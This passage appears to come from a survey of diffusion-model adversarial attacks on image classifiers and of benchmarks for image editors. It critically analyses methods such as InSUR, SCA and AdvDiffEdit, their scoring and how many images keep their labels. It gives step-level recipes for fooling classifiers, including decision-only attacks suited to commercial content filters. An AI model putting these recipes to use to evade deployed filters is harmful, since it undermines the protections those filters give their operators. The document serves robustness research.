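Poor transfer also has a technical cause. A classifier can evaluate a finished picture, but the attack has to alter an unfinished one. Many pictures fit the words "a dog sitting on the floor", so an early latent can still develop in many directions. A change that misleads the classifier early on may have no effect by the end, because the text guidance has since changed the picture. The gradient's direction therefore shifts from step to step, and the attack's later changes keep cancelling its earlier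 ones. Computing gradients through all the remaining steps would avoid this, but it is slow. The search may also then exploit weaknesses in the generator instead of the classifier, which is how Hu, Wang and colleagues explain SD-NAE's tendency to drift from its instruction.

They propose a compromise called InSUR, short for "instruction uncertainty reduction", in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. Its sampler, ResAdv-DDIM, makes a rough forecast of the finished picture. Let f be one ordinary denoising step and g a shortcut that covers all the remaining denoising in at most four large jumps. At each step the program

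1. computes g(x), a rough finished version of the current latent x, and shows it to the classifier;
2. adjusts x to increase the classifier's error on g(x), stopping early if the attack already looks likely to succeed;
3. applies f to the adjusted x and moves on.

The forecast takes little computation because DDIM can skip steps. When the ViT-B classifier supplied the gradients, average success over six classifiers rose from 43.3% without the forecast to 54.7% with one jump and 60.1% with up to four. The time per picture rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

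InSUR begins its attack after the first quarter of the denoising. From that point, it also generates a reference image from the same latent and sentence without the attack, and limits the distance between the two. This reference serves the purpose that the original photograph serves in image editing. If the classifier recognises the reference and the attacked image looks almost the same, the object is probably still there. The average LPIPS distance between the attacked and reference images is 0.03 to 0.04 for InSUR and about 0.46 for SD-NAE.

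Hu and colleagues prefer this comparison to a CLIP score because an attack can also affect CLIP. In their tests, the scores depended on whether the attack had used a vision transformer, the same type of network as in the CLIP model they used for scoring. Any study that relies on CLIP to confirm the label may have the same problem.

The image and its twin come from the same sentence, but only one fools the classifier, so the wording explains little about why. Hu and colleagues describe the differences between the two as local patterns, such as fog added to a castle or altered light on a jellyfish.

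InSUR also varies the strength of the text guidance across the picture. The prompts name only an object, and Stable Diffusion tends to give such objects plain backgrounds, which give the attack little to alter. InSUR uses the usual guidance formula with s = 3 in the middle and s = 0.3 in a border one sixteenth of the picture wide, so the text still controls the object but the border can fill with almost anything. The benefit is small: removing the text's influence from the border raised success from 48.3% to 52.3% under a tight limit on the distance from the twin, and success was 75.9% either way under a looser limit. After the attack, the program also blends the attacked border into the twin's, which makes the two look somewhat more alike.

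### Counting only errors that leave a broader category

If the prompt asks for a great white shark and the classifier answers "tiger shark", ImageNet's usual scoring counts an error, but the error may not reflect a weakness in the classifier. The generator may have drawn a shark that fits either name, or the attack may have turned one species into the other. Hu and colleagues therefore score by a broader category, here "fish", which contains 16 ImageNet labels. The attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer isn't a fish.

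Hu and colleagues took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary that links each ImageNet label to a chain of increasingly general terms. They removed terms that were too broad, such as "animal" and "vehicle", and chose one level of the remaining hierarchy. They kept the 39 categories with more than three ImageNet labels. The prompt names both the category and the label, as in "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe".

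The category "dog" covers 118 labels. If the prompt asks for a Siberian husky and the classifier answers "malamute", that no longer counts as an error, because both are dogs. "Timber wolf" still counts as an error, because wolves have their own category. Under this rule, a person checking the labels wouldn't need to tell similar breeds apart.

The table shows average success over six classifiers under both rules. It includes only pictures whose twin the classifier labeled correctly, so errors on plain generated pictures don't inflate the figures.

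| Source of gradients | InSUR, exact label | InSUR, broader category | SD-NAE, exact label | SD-NAE, broader category | VENOM, exact label | VENOM, broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.0 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| ViT-B | 69.7 | 55.4 | 51.7 | 33.6 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 75.8 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 36.1 | 44.6 | 45.0 |

InSUR loses 14 to 18 points under the broader rule, and SD-NAE loses 16 to 31. Hu and colleagues didn't rescore the same pictures, and they changed the prompts, the set of labels and the goal of the attack along with the rule, so these drops don't measure the share of errors that stayed within a category. VENOM's scores may be nearly constant because an attack that aims for a more distant label can make up for the stricter count.

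The rule makes an even larger difference to the twins. With ResNet-50 as the source of gradients, the classifiers gave the exact label to 15.1% of InSUR's attacked pictures. Among pictures whose twins they labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on 62.0% and failed on 38.0%. These figures imply that the classifiers labelled at most about 40% of the twins correctly (15.1/38.0). The same calculation for broader categories gives an upper limit of about 68%. Many errors on plain generated pictures therefore seem to be confusions between similar classes, although naming the category in the prompt probably helped too. A study that counted every wrong exact label as a success would have reported a success rate of 84.9% for InSUR.

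Scoring by category also has gaps. The categories differ greatly in size, so an attack on a picture of a dog has to move the classifier's answer outside a group of 118 labels, while an attack on a picture of a skirt has to move it outside a group of only four. WordNet also sorts things by kind, and a picture can contain several kinds of thing. "Mosque" belongs to the category "building" and "dome" to "roof", so a classifier that labels a picture of a domed mosque "dome" is wrong under either rule. "Boat" and "ship" are also separate categories, so an attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes a sailing boat for a pirate ship. The rule also can't detect that an object has disappeared from the picture, so the comparison with the twin is still necessary.

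### Objects in three dimensions

InSUR can also attack three-dimensional objects, which can be viewed from many angles. It uses Trellis, a model that generates an object from text in two stages, first a coarse shape and then the surface detail. InSUR attacks only the surface detail. In each round it predicts the finished object, renders it from a random camera position and uses the classifier's gradient on that view. The result must also fool the classifier from positions that the attack hasn't tried.

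Hu and colleagues tested videos of the rotating objects and counted ResNet-50's most frequent category across the frames as its answer. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of the objects that ResNet-50 had recognised before, compared with 45.1% without the forecast. But ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked objects, even by broader category, so the attack was never tested fairly on the other four fifths. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 102 recognised objects. The attack also worked in another program, Blender, with different lighting and materials, though less well. ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked objects was 20.0% there, up from 7.7% in the original renderer. When the attack was made without the forecast, accuracy in Blender was 59.1%.

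## SCA and AdvDiffEdit: using text to hold an image's meaning in place

In most of the attacks so far, the text specifies what to add or generate, such as snow, a red background or a picture of a cat. SCA and AdvDiffEdit, which both attack photographs, instead use text to describe what the photograph already shows and should keep showing while the program searches the noise from which a diffusion model rebuilds the picture. SCA keeps the description fixed throughout, while AdvDiffEdit reduces the text's influence when the attack would otherwise fail.

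### Noise maps that carry the photograph

DDIM inversion looks for a single starting noise that leads back to the photograph, and small errors add up along the way. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, avoid this by storing noise for every step. They use a kind of sampling that adds a little fresh noise each time it removes some:

z_{t−1} = μ_t + σ_t · w_t

Here μ_t is the diffusion model's estimate of the next, cleaner latent, w_t is random noise and σ_t sets its amount. To invert a photograph, the program makes a noisy copy of its latent at every noise level, drawing new noise for each copy. It then solves for the noise that leads from each copy to the next:

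w_t = (z_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t

These solutions are the "edit-friendly noise maps", which Pan and colleagues took from earlier work on image editing. Running the sampler with them returns the original latent exactly, because each map corrects the error in the model's estimate. The maps also vary more than ordinary sampling noise and imprint the photograph more strongly on the result.

The text comes from LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also takes images as input. For a photograph of a coffee cup, it described the white cup, the saucer, the silver spoon, the flowered tablecloth and the heart in the foam. The description guides both the inversion and the later denoising. Together, the detailed description and fixed noise maps are meant to prevent semantic drift, in which a small change to the latent changes what the picture shows.

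The attack then uses the classifier's gradients to shift only the starting noise over ten rounds, by at most 0.1 per entry. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1. Computing gradients through every denoising step would take too much memory, so the program estimates them by nudging the starting noise in random directions and recording how the picture changes. With this estimate, the attack fooled five classifiers 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 30.7% for a cruder shortcut from earlier attacks.

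### SCA's results

Pan and colleagues attacked four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each resulting set of images on nine others. They mainly compare their attack with ACA, a 2023 attack that also searches a diffusion model's latent. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier misclassified.

| Attacked classifier | Attacked classifier, SCA | Attacked classifier, ACA | Nine others, SCA | Nine others, ACA |
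|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 91.4 | 89.8 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| ViT-B | 89.0 | 87.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

SCA's published averages are three to four points higher than ACA's, but only SCA's include results on the attacked classifier. When those results are excluded, as in the last two columns, the two attacks transfer equally well.

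SCA's main advantages over ACA are speed and closeness to the original image. It takes 9.85 seconds per image, compared with 125.33 for ACA, mainly because its faster sampler needs only 10 to 20 steps. Its average LPIPS distance from the original photographs is 0.136, against 0.597 for ACA, and its CLIP similarity to them is 0.890, against 0.744. On automatic quality measures that don't use the original, SCA and ACA score about the same, and both beat the untouched photographs on several measures. Pan and colleagues point out that the training data for such measures include many retouched pictures, so a high score may reflect a retouched look more than realism.

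### What the description contributes

To test the text's effect, Pan and colleagues repeated the attack on the coffee cup image with other captions. The picture changed much more with BLIP-2's short caption, which mentions only the cup and the heart in the foam, than with the long description. With no text, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed.

They attribute this failure to overly strong constraints, which is puzzling, since removing the text should loosen them. Guidance offers a better explanation. Strong guidance magnifies small errors in DDIM inversion, and it would magnify the attack's small shift in the same way. Without text, nothing amplifies the shift, and the noise maps keep the image from changing. If this is right, the image is preserved mostly by the noise maps, and the text allows the attack to make larger changes while also limiting what those changes can be. However,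 the published example is a single image.

A description also preserves only what it mentions, and the method doesn't require LLaVA-NeXT to name the ImageNet label. If the description is "a small brown dog on a lawn", a terrier of the wrong breed still fits. Even so, many images must have kept their labelled object, because Swin-B correctly classified 48.0% of the images made against ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 got only 5.5% right. If Swin-B seldom names an object that isn't there, ResNet-50's accuracy on the valid images was at most about 11%.

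### An attack that learns one bit at a time

SCA needs gradients, which the operator of a commercial content filter won't share. Other attacks use the classifier's confidence scores instead. Song and colleagues use them to search over edit instructions, and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses them to steer the denoising itself. Scores show an attacker how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. AdvDiffEdit, which Wang and Cullina present in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), uses only whether the classifier's top answer is still correct.

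It builds on SDEdit, an editor that adds some noise to a photograph and then denoises it, guided by a text prompt. The edit strength t ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise).

1. **Add partial noise.** The program starts at t = 0.3 and draws up to 50 different noises.
2. **Test a one-step estimate.** For each noisy latent z_t, the diffusion model predicts the noise e, and the program removes all of it at once: estimate = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · e) / √α_t. It decodes the estimate, queries the classifier and keeps the first noise that flips the decision. If none does, it weakens the guidance and tries a higher t, up to 0.6.
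3. **Refine.** It takes small random steps away from the chosen noise and accepts a step only if the decision stays flipped and the picture moves closer to the photograph.
4. **Denoise.** It runs the remaining denoising steps in full.
5. **Repeat with less noise.** If the finished picture no longer fools the classifier, the program starts again from that picture at a lower t, but not below 0.2. It makes at most five passes.

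Like InSUR's forecast, the one-step estimate saves time but can differ from the finished picture. Suppose the estimate lies a distance m inside the region that the classifier gets wrong, and the finished picture differs from the estimate by at most Δ(t). The flip is then sure to survive if m ≥ Δ(t). Wang and Cullina expect Δ(t) to shrink as t falls, so they look for a flip at high noise and secure it at lower noise. The program can't measure m from one bit, so it must finish the picture and check.

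### AdvDiffEdit on 1,000 photographs

Wang and Cullina attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per image. They compared AdvDiffEdit with two older one-bit attacks that search the pixels, and with attacks that get more feedback, including Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a picture. The middle columns give the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong.

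| Attack | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B | Swin-B | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 20,000 queries | 93.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 126.0 | 0.052 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, 5,000 queries | 92.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 115.0 | 0.043 |
| AdvDiffEdit | 96.8 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 68.2 | 0.144 |
| Natural Color Fool | 89.6 | 71.4 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 0.383 |
| ACA | 88.8 | 65.2 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 63.4 | 0.137 |
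| DiffAttack | 96.3 | 75.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 | 62.2 | 0.127 |

The pixel attacks barely transfer. The other three classifiers get about 8% of Boundary Attack's images wrong, which is about the same error rate that the same three architectures had on unaltered photographs in Pan and colleagues' test. AdvDiffEdit transfers about as well as DiffAttack, which uses gradients.

It also works against purification. In a test with images made against ViT-B, 67.5% still caused errors after DiffPure was applied, compared with 20.9% for Boundary Attack. This is unsurprising, since each image had already been through a similar cycle of noising and denoising, and the program kept it because it still caused an error afterward.

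Most photographs need a strong edit to fool the classifier. Wang and Cullina tested four limits on edit strength and measured the success rate against ResNet-50 at each one, with and without about 1,000 extra queries for refinement.

| Highest strength allowed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without refinement | 5.6 | 35.5 | 75.4 | 97.3 |
| Success with refinement | 5.4 | 30.7 | 72.4 | 93.7 |

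With refinement, two thirds of the successes need a strength above 0.4, whereas Prompt2Perturb never goes above 0.05 on this scale. Refinement lowers the success rate by at most five points, and in the published example it removes visible artefacts. But it can't restore detail that the noise has wiped out, and Wang and Cullina acknowledge that stronger noise causes more semantic drift and worse images. They regard the need for high strengths as a sign that the attack produces "semantic flips" instead of pixel noise. However, a change of meaning could also make the original label wrong, and they report neither LPIPS nor a human check of labels at each strength.

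AdvDiffEdit draws up to fifty noise samples and keeps one that fools the classifier, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary edit of the same strength would fool it. The missing control is a single SDEdit edit at that strength, with noise drawn once.

### When the text gets in the way

While denoising, the program keeps checking whether the flip is being lost and reduces the guidance if it is. Wang and Cullina describe this as trading adherence to the prompt for a more robust attack.

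If the prompt says "a photo of a terrier", guidance pulls the unfinished picture toward something that looks like a terrier, and the classifier begins to recognise one. The text is then working as a safeguard should, but the program responds by weakening the text's influence. The text therefore has the least influence on the images where it conflicts most with the attack, which are the ones whose labels most need checking.

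The safeguard may not have been active in Wang and Cullina's ImageNet tests. They don't specify a prompt for those tests, and the prompt is optional. Without one, the program sets guidance to zero. The main things preserving the photograph are the cap on strength and the refinement step, which compares pixels without using labels.

Still, changed labels can't explain most of ResNet-50's errors. It recognised 3.2% of the images and Swin-B recognised 49.7%, so by the same reasoning as for SCA, ResNet-50's accuracy on valid images was at most about 6%. Swin-B's errors are harder to interpret, because if about half the images had lost their original label, Swin-B might be right about nearly all the images.

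### Does distortion explain transfer?

Images from diffusion attacks often fool classifiers other than the one attacked, as Instruct2Attack's did. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ObjectAdv* that this happens mainly because the attacks visibly distort the images. If a dog is smeared beyond recognition, any classifier will miss it, so fooling several classifiers doesn't show that they share a weakness.

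They credit the idea to Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, but that group's claim covered only pictures generated from random noise, such as SD-NAE's. The same researchers called edited photographs "visually almost identical" to the originals and considered all of them valid. DiffAttack's edits still fooled three classifiers it hadn't attacked on 50.4% to 70.8% of images. The study that raised the objection therefore suggests that edits of photographs can transfer without obvious distortion, although the researchers judged this by their own inspection.

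When Zhao and colleagues discarded low-quality images, success rates fell steeply for most rival attacks. One of their two filters requires a PSNR above 22; a higher PSNR means the pixels of two images agree more closely. With this filter, DiffAttack's average success rate over six classifiers fell from 67.8% to 36.7%.

But success on ResNet-50, the attacked classifier, fell just as steeply, from 96.3% to 54.2%. If Zhao and colleagues had counted only the images that passed, this rate should have stayed near 96%. They seem to have counted every discarded image as a failed attack, which lowers all the scores whether or not distortion helps transfer. Dividing the average success on the five other classifiers by the success on ResNet-50 roughly corrects for this.

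| Attack | Success on ResNet-50, all images | Success on ResNet-50, after PSNR filter | Others relative to ResNet-50, all images | Others relative to ResNet-50, after PSNR filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 96.3 | 54.2 | 64% | 61% |
| DiffAttack with a mask | 92.1 | 71.7 | 40% | 40% |
| ACA | 90.0 | 12.5 | 65% | 54% |
| VENOM | 98.7 | 23.2 | 51% | 69% |
| ObjectAdv | 99.2 | 98.5 | 46% | 41% |

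For DiffAttack, the images closest to their photographs transfer almost as well as the full set, and for VENOM they transfer better. Only ACA gives the objection much support. (For a further attack, AdvDiff, so few images passed that the ratio means little.)

The filters also favour ObjectAdv for reasons unrelated to labels. PSNR is computed over the whole image, and ObjectAdv changes only the object, so the untouched background raises its score. Late in the denoising, ObjectAdv replaces the correct class name in the prompt with a similar class, such as "cockatoo" for a lorikeet. A lorikeet turned into a convincing cockatoo could easily pass the PSNR filter. The second filter uses FID, which compares sets of images, so it is unclear how a single image could pass or fail it.

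SCA provides more direct evidence against distortion being the main cause of transfer. It transfers as well as ACA in the same test, though ACA's images are more than four times as far from the photographs by LPIPS. AdvDiffEdit's results also support this. It changes images less than half as much as Natural Color Fool but fools the other three classifiers more often, 59.5% against 43.6% on average.

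This reply depends on LPIPS figures that vary suspiciously between studies. Pan and colleagues report a distance of 0.597 for ACA, Zhao and colleagues about 0.34, and Wang and Cullina 0.137. If the lowest figure is right, SCA has no advantage to explain. The higher figures seem more credible, because Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

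Their study of 346 people shows that the objection is right about visibility. Participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). DiffAttack's images averaged −1.39, compared with 1.00 for real photographs in the same sessions, and ACA's averaged −1.16, compared with 0.72. The study didn't test images from SCA or AdvDiffEdit. None of 15 automatic measures that compare an image with its original tracked the ratings reliably, so a low LPIPS doesn't establish that people would miss the changes SCA and AdvDiffEdit make.

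But when Fazlija and colleagues tested the images on four more classifiers, they found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of them it fooled. This is the best evidence against distortion as the general explanation, because it relies on people's judgements instead of LPIPS.

Some images that transfer may look clean and still be doubtful examples of their labels. *NatADiff* (2025) steers images toward the overlap between the right class and a wrong one. It attributes its strong transfer to the features of the wrong class that the diffusion model adds as a result, which aren't specific to one classifier. If an image is ambiguous in this way, several classifiers could agree on the wrong answer with some justification. Neither a quality filter nor a realism rating would catch this, so people would have to name the object in the images that transfer.

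## EditVal and later tests: whether editors change only what they are told to

Testing a classifier with edited images depends on the editor making the requested change and leaving the labelled object alone. Most studies so far used editors from 2022 and 2023, which often failed at one or the other. The best editors of 2026 are much more reliable, but very few researchers have used them to test image classifiers.

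A changed label can make a classifier look worse than it is. An editor that ignores the instruction makes the edit seem less harmful than it would be if carried out, because the classifier sees nearly the original photograph.

### Eight editors and thirteen kinds of edit

In *EDITVAL*, Basu, Saberi and colleagues (2023) tested eight editing methods on 92 photographs from COCO. Their 648 edits cover 13 types, such as adding an object, changing a colour or replacing the background. Three paid workers compared each edited image with its source and gave three separate ratings from 0 to 3 for how well the editor had made the change, preserved the main object's other properties, and preserved the rest of the picture.

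InstructPix2Pix, null-text inversion and SINE, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph, were best at making the requested changes. Of these, only the first two also preserved the rest of the image well. This is somewhat reassuring about Instruct2Attack, LANCE and Text-Guided Corruptions, which used those two editors.

The ratings differed by type of edit. Most methods changed colours fairly well, and InstructPix2Pix and null-text inversion did best. Changing the background was difficult for all eight methods. In one example, SINE and DreamBooth changed the background behind a car but also altered the car's size and the viewing angle. LANCE's volunteers had also given background edits their lowest score.

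For six types of edit, Basu and colleagues also scored the results automatically with OwL-ViT, a detector that searches a picture for objects named in text. By this measure, the eight methods succeeded in only 35% to 55% of attempts to add an object and 0% to 30% of attempts to add one in a particular place. Most succeeded in no more than 15% of attempts to move an object.

Even the figures for added objects may be too high. According to the paper, both the old and the new object must be present, but the published procedure checks only for the new one. If an editor turned a bench into a ball when asked to "Add a ball to the bench", the edit would pass even though the image no longer matched its label.

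The human ratings are also noisy. At least 76% of the tasks had a majority answer among the three workers, but three people choosing at random among four answers would produce a majority 62.5% of the time. The ratings are still informative when averaged over many images, but much less so for any single image.

A method can also score well on preservation by changing very little. DiffEdit was the worst of the eight at making the requested changes, but among the best at keeping the object and its surroundings intact. When editors failed to move an object, the output also tended to resemble the original. High similarity between the two images may therefore mean either that the edit was precise or that the editor failed to make it.

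In the Instruct2Attack ablation, the benign instruction "make it in snow" lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.6 points, but InstructPix2Pix may not have added snow to every photograph. If it added snow to just a third of them and left the others intact, snow itself would lower accuracy by about 17 points. That is only a quarter of the 67.6 points lost in the full attack, so the search would remain the main cause.

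### What newer editors do better

InstructPix2Pix was among the best editors of 2023, but later ones are far ahead of it. *WEAVE* (Chow, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on GEdit-Bench, a set of editing tasks that an automatic judge scores out of 10. MagicBrush in the table is InstructPix2Pix further trained on edits that people had checked. FLUX.1 Kontext and Bagel are editors from 2025.

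| Editor | Background | Colour | Object added | Object replaced | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 3.94 | 5.40 | 3.07 | 3.48 | 1.50 |
| MagicBrush | 6.17 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 5.10 | 4.13 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 7.06 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.13 | 6.76 |
| Bagel | 7.44 | 6.99 | 7.94 | 7.31 | 7.37 |

MagicBrush's large gain on backgrounds suggests that much of InstructPix2Pix's weakness came from its machine-made training data. But the table gives one score per edit type, so it doesn't show whether the newer editors improved at following the instruction, preserving everything else, or both.

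Several benchmarks from 2026 score instruction-following and preservation of the source image separately. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 editors on 16 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro were the best at following instructions and were also among the three most consistent at preserving the source image. The best editors therefore don't seem to preserve images merely by leaving them unchanged, as DiffEdit did.

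*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) applies a stricter test, with tasks such as marking the point where two lines cross. Nano Banana Pro made the requested edit in 53.0% of cases, and in 48.7% it also left everything else as it should be. About one in twelve of its successful edits therefore changed something they shouldn't have. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit passed in 13.4% of cases and two versions of FLUX in about 11%. Most of their passes came from tasks that required suppressing something instead of drawing it. InstructPix2Pix never passed.

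The broadest comparison is RISEBench++, from *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks in which the editor has to work out what the picture should show, such as a scene at a later time or the solution to a puzzle. A judge model scores each output from 1 to 5 on three criteria. It scores instruction following by comparing the output with a reference text or picture, consistency by comparing whatever the instruction didn't mention with the source image, and plausibility by looking for visual defects in the changed parts. A task counts as solved only if all three scores are 5, and the table gives the percentage solved.

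| Editor | All tasks | Changes over time | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 56.6 | 67.5 | 27.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50.8 | 67.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 44.9 | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 41.7 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 14.1 | 19.5 | 1.0 |

These scores mostly measure reasoning rather than the ability to carry out a simple request, such as making the background red. FLUX.1 Kontext scored about 7 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench's background and colour edits but solved only 6.4% of the single-image tasks in this benchmark. Yang and colleagues also found that the leading editors were already strong on consistency. When they had a language model work out the answer first and write an explicit prompt, a small version of FLUX.2 solved 40.5% of the tasks, up from 12.9%. Instructions in classifier tests are usually explicit already, so newer editors should carry them out more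 often than these scores suggest.

Snow edits can still change far more than the weather. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) mentions that FLUX.2 Dev, given "Make it snowy winter", sometimes generates a new scene instead of editing the photograph, though it doesn't report how often. The new scene may contain the right kind of object, but it no longer provides a controlled comparison with the original.

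### How far automatic judges agree with people

Large studies produce too many images for people to inspect them all, so models assign most of these scores. Yang and colleagues checked their model judges against four people who scored 200 edits made by two editors. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the images in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.84 for following the instruction but only 0.61 for preserving the rest of the image. The judge they chose for visual defects reached 0.41.

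Correlations can be low simply because nearly all the images deserve a high score, so their ranking depends on small differences. That may explain the low correlation for defects, where the judge's average error was only 0.27 points. It explains less of the low correlation for preservation, where the average error was 0.58 points, compared with 0.48 for following the instruction. The judge is therefore less reliable on preservation, which matters most for an image's label.

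The choice of judge also matters. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect images from editing, five people rated whether 300 edits had succeeded, and pairs of raters agreed 82.1% of the time on average. A Gemini model matched the majority on 87.0% of the edits, but a Qwen model did so on only 71.9%. Gemini's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.60. Together, Gemini's two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of the edits.

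Some tests of judges leave out the difficult cases. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes image pairs for testing whether a judge prefers the same edit as people do, but it keeps only pairs on which all five annotators agreed. A judge could do well on these pairs and still be unreliable on harder cases, such as a half-buried bus or a dog of uncertain breed.

Many automatic checks don't test whether the rest of the image is preserved. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4V to judge a background edit by whether the new background matches the instruction, so an image with the requested beach would pass even if the dog had disappeared.

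*SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a method that would suit classifier studies better. For each edit, a language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the edit passes only if every answer is right. A classifier study could include the label among the facts that must stay the same. The second model can make mistakes, so people would need to check a sample.

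### Edits meant to change the right answer

Some researchers use editors to deliberately change the correct answer to a question about an image. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* to train and test vision-language models, which answer such questions. They started with 5,079 multiple-choice questions and processed each in three steps.

1. **Plan.** A language model that can see the picture picks one of the wrong options and writes an instruction that would make it right. The instruction may change only one object or one attribute, and has to list what should stay the same.
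2. **Edit.** Qwen-Image-3.0 carries out the instruction.
3. **Check.** A vision-language model compares the two images and rejects poor edits.

Sun and colleagues report that editing succeeded for 4,396 of the 5,079 questions, or 86.6%. This is the share that passed the editing stage, before the comparison in step 3, not the share of images in which the right answer changed as intended. Only 2,959 pairs passed that comparison, which is 67.3% of the edited images and 58.3% of the original questions.

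Even the 58.3% depends on a model's judgement. Under the published prompt for the check, the model sees both images and the instruction, then scores how faithfully the editor followed the instruction. The prompt doesn't include the question or the old and new answers, so the model isn't directly asked whether the answer changed. Sun and colleagues say they reviewed all the AI-generated content themselves, but they report no results from a human check of the pairs in their account of the pipeline.

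They then tested several vision-language models on 594 of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models that hadn't been trained on such pairs. The fourth column, calculated from the third, shows the highest score a model could have received if Sun and colleagues had kept using the old answer after editing.

| Model | Original images | Edited images, new answer | Edited images, old answer (at most) | Both images right |
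|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 72.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 62.0 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 47.6 |

All four models did better on the edited images than on the originals. One likely reason is that the planning model had to avoid tiny details, while some of the original questions may depend on them. A study that scored the edited images against the original answers would have shown Qwen3.8's accuracy falling from 72.1% to 20.7% or less, mostly because correct answers would have been marked wrong.

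The edits responsible are small and local, such as a new colour or shape, so an LPIPS limit like Instruct2Attack's would hardly restrict them.

Sun and colleagues take the low scores in the last column as evidence that the models don't base their answers on the images. But these scores are close to what we would expect if success on one image were independent of success on the other. For Qwen3.8, 72.1% of 79.3% is 57.1%, and the measured score is 57.6%. Some questions are probably easy on both images, which would raise the score. Failed edits would lower it, because a model that answers correctly about an unchanged image won't give the new answer the test expects. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from failed edits.

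Some changes are much easier to make than others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports how many candidate images passed inspection when the aim was to change the correct answer to something unusual.

| What had to change | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
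| Position relative to another object | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of objects | 302 | 36.4% |

The rejected images include ambiguous and low-quality ones, so these figures don't measure only how well the editor followed instructions. But the editor is most dependable for shape and colour, and both can define an ImageNet category. InstructPix2Pix might ignore a request for a white red fox, while a 2026 editor is more likely to produce a convincing Arctic fox. Better editors therefore make fewer accidental label changes but are more likely to change the label when the instruction is badly chosen, so the wording of instructions still needs checking.

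### Tests of classifiers and vision-language models

No published study appears to report how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lose when one of the newer editors (Nano Banana, Qwen-Image or FLUX.2) changes a photograph's background, weather or colour without a search for edits that fool them. The attack by Song and colleagues, described earlier, used FLUX.2 against such classifiers but kept the instructions that worked best. Li's 2026 background test covers one classifier from each of 40 architecture families, but it pastes objects onto real scenes instead of using an editor.

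*VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) provides some evidence that a newer editor's artefacts do not cause errors in vision-language models. Researchers took about 1,000 image pairs, had Nano Banana reconstruct one image in some of them, and retested the models, whose scores barely changed. LANCE used reconstructions as the same kind of control, with an equally reassuring result. However, the test covers only reproduction of an image, and an editor may leave more traces when it has to generate new content. The models tested also differ from ImageNet classifiers, which may be more sensitive to texture.

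*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* describes another useful precaution, which is to have a Gemini image model regenerate the unedited pictures too, with instructions to keep everything important the same. Both sets then come from the same generator, so its general style can't explain a difference between them.

Other studies use newer editors to answer different questions. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer is faithful by having FLUX.1 Kontext Max or Nano Banana change a visual detail cited in the explanation. It therefore gives no figure for lost accuracy. Switching editors made little difference, while the language model that planned the edits mattered more.

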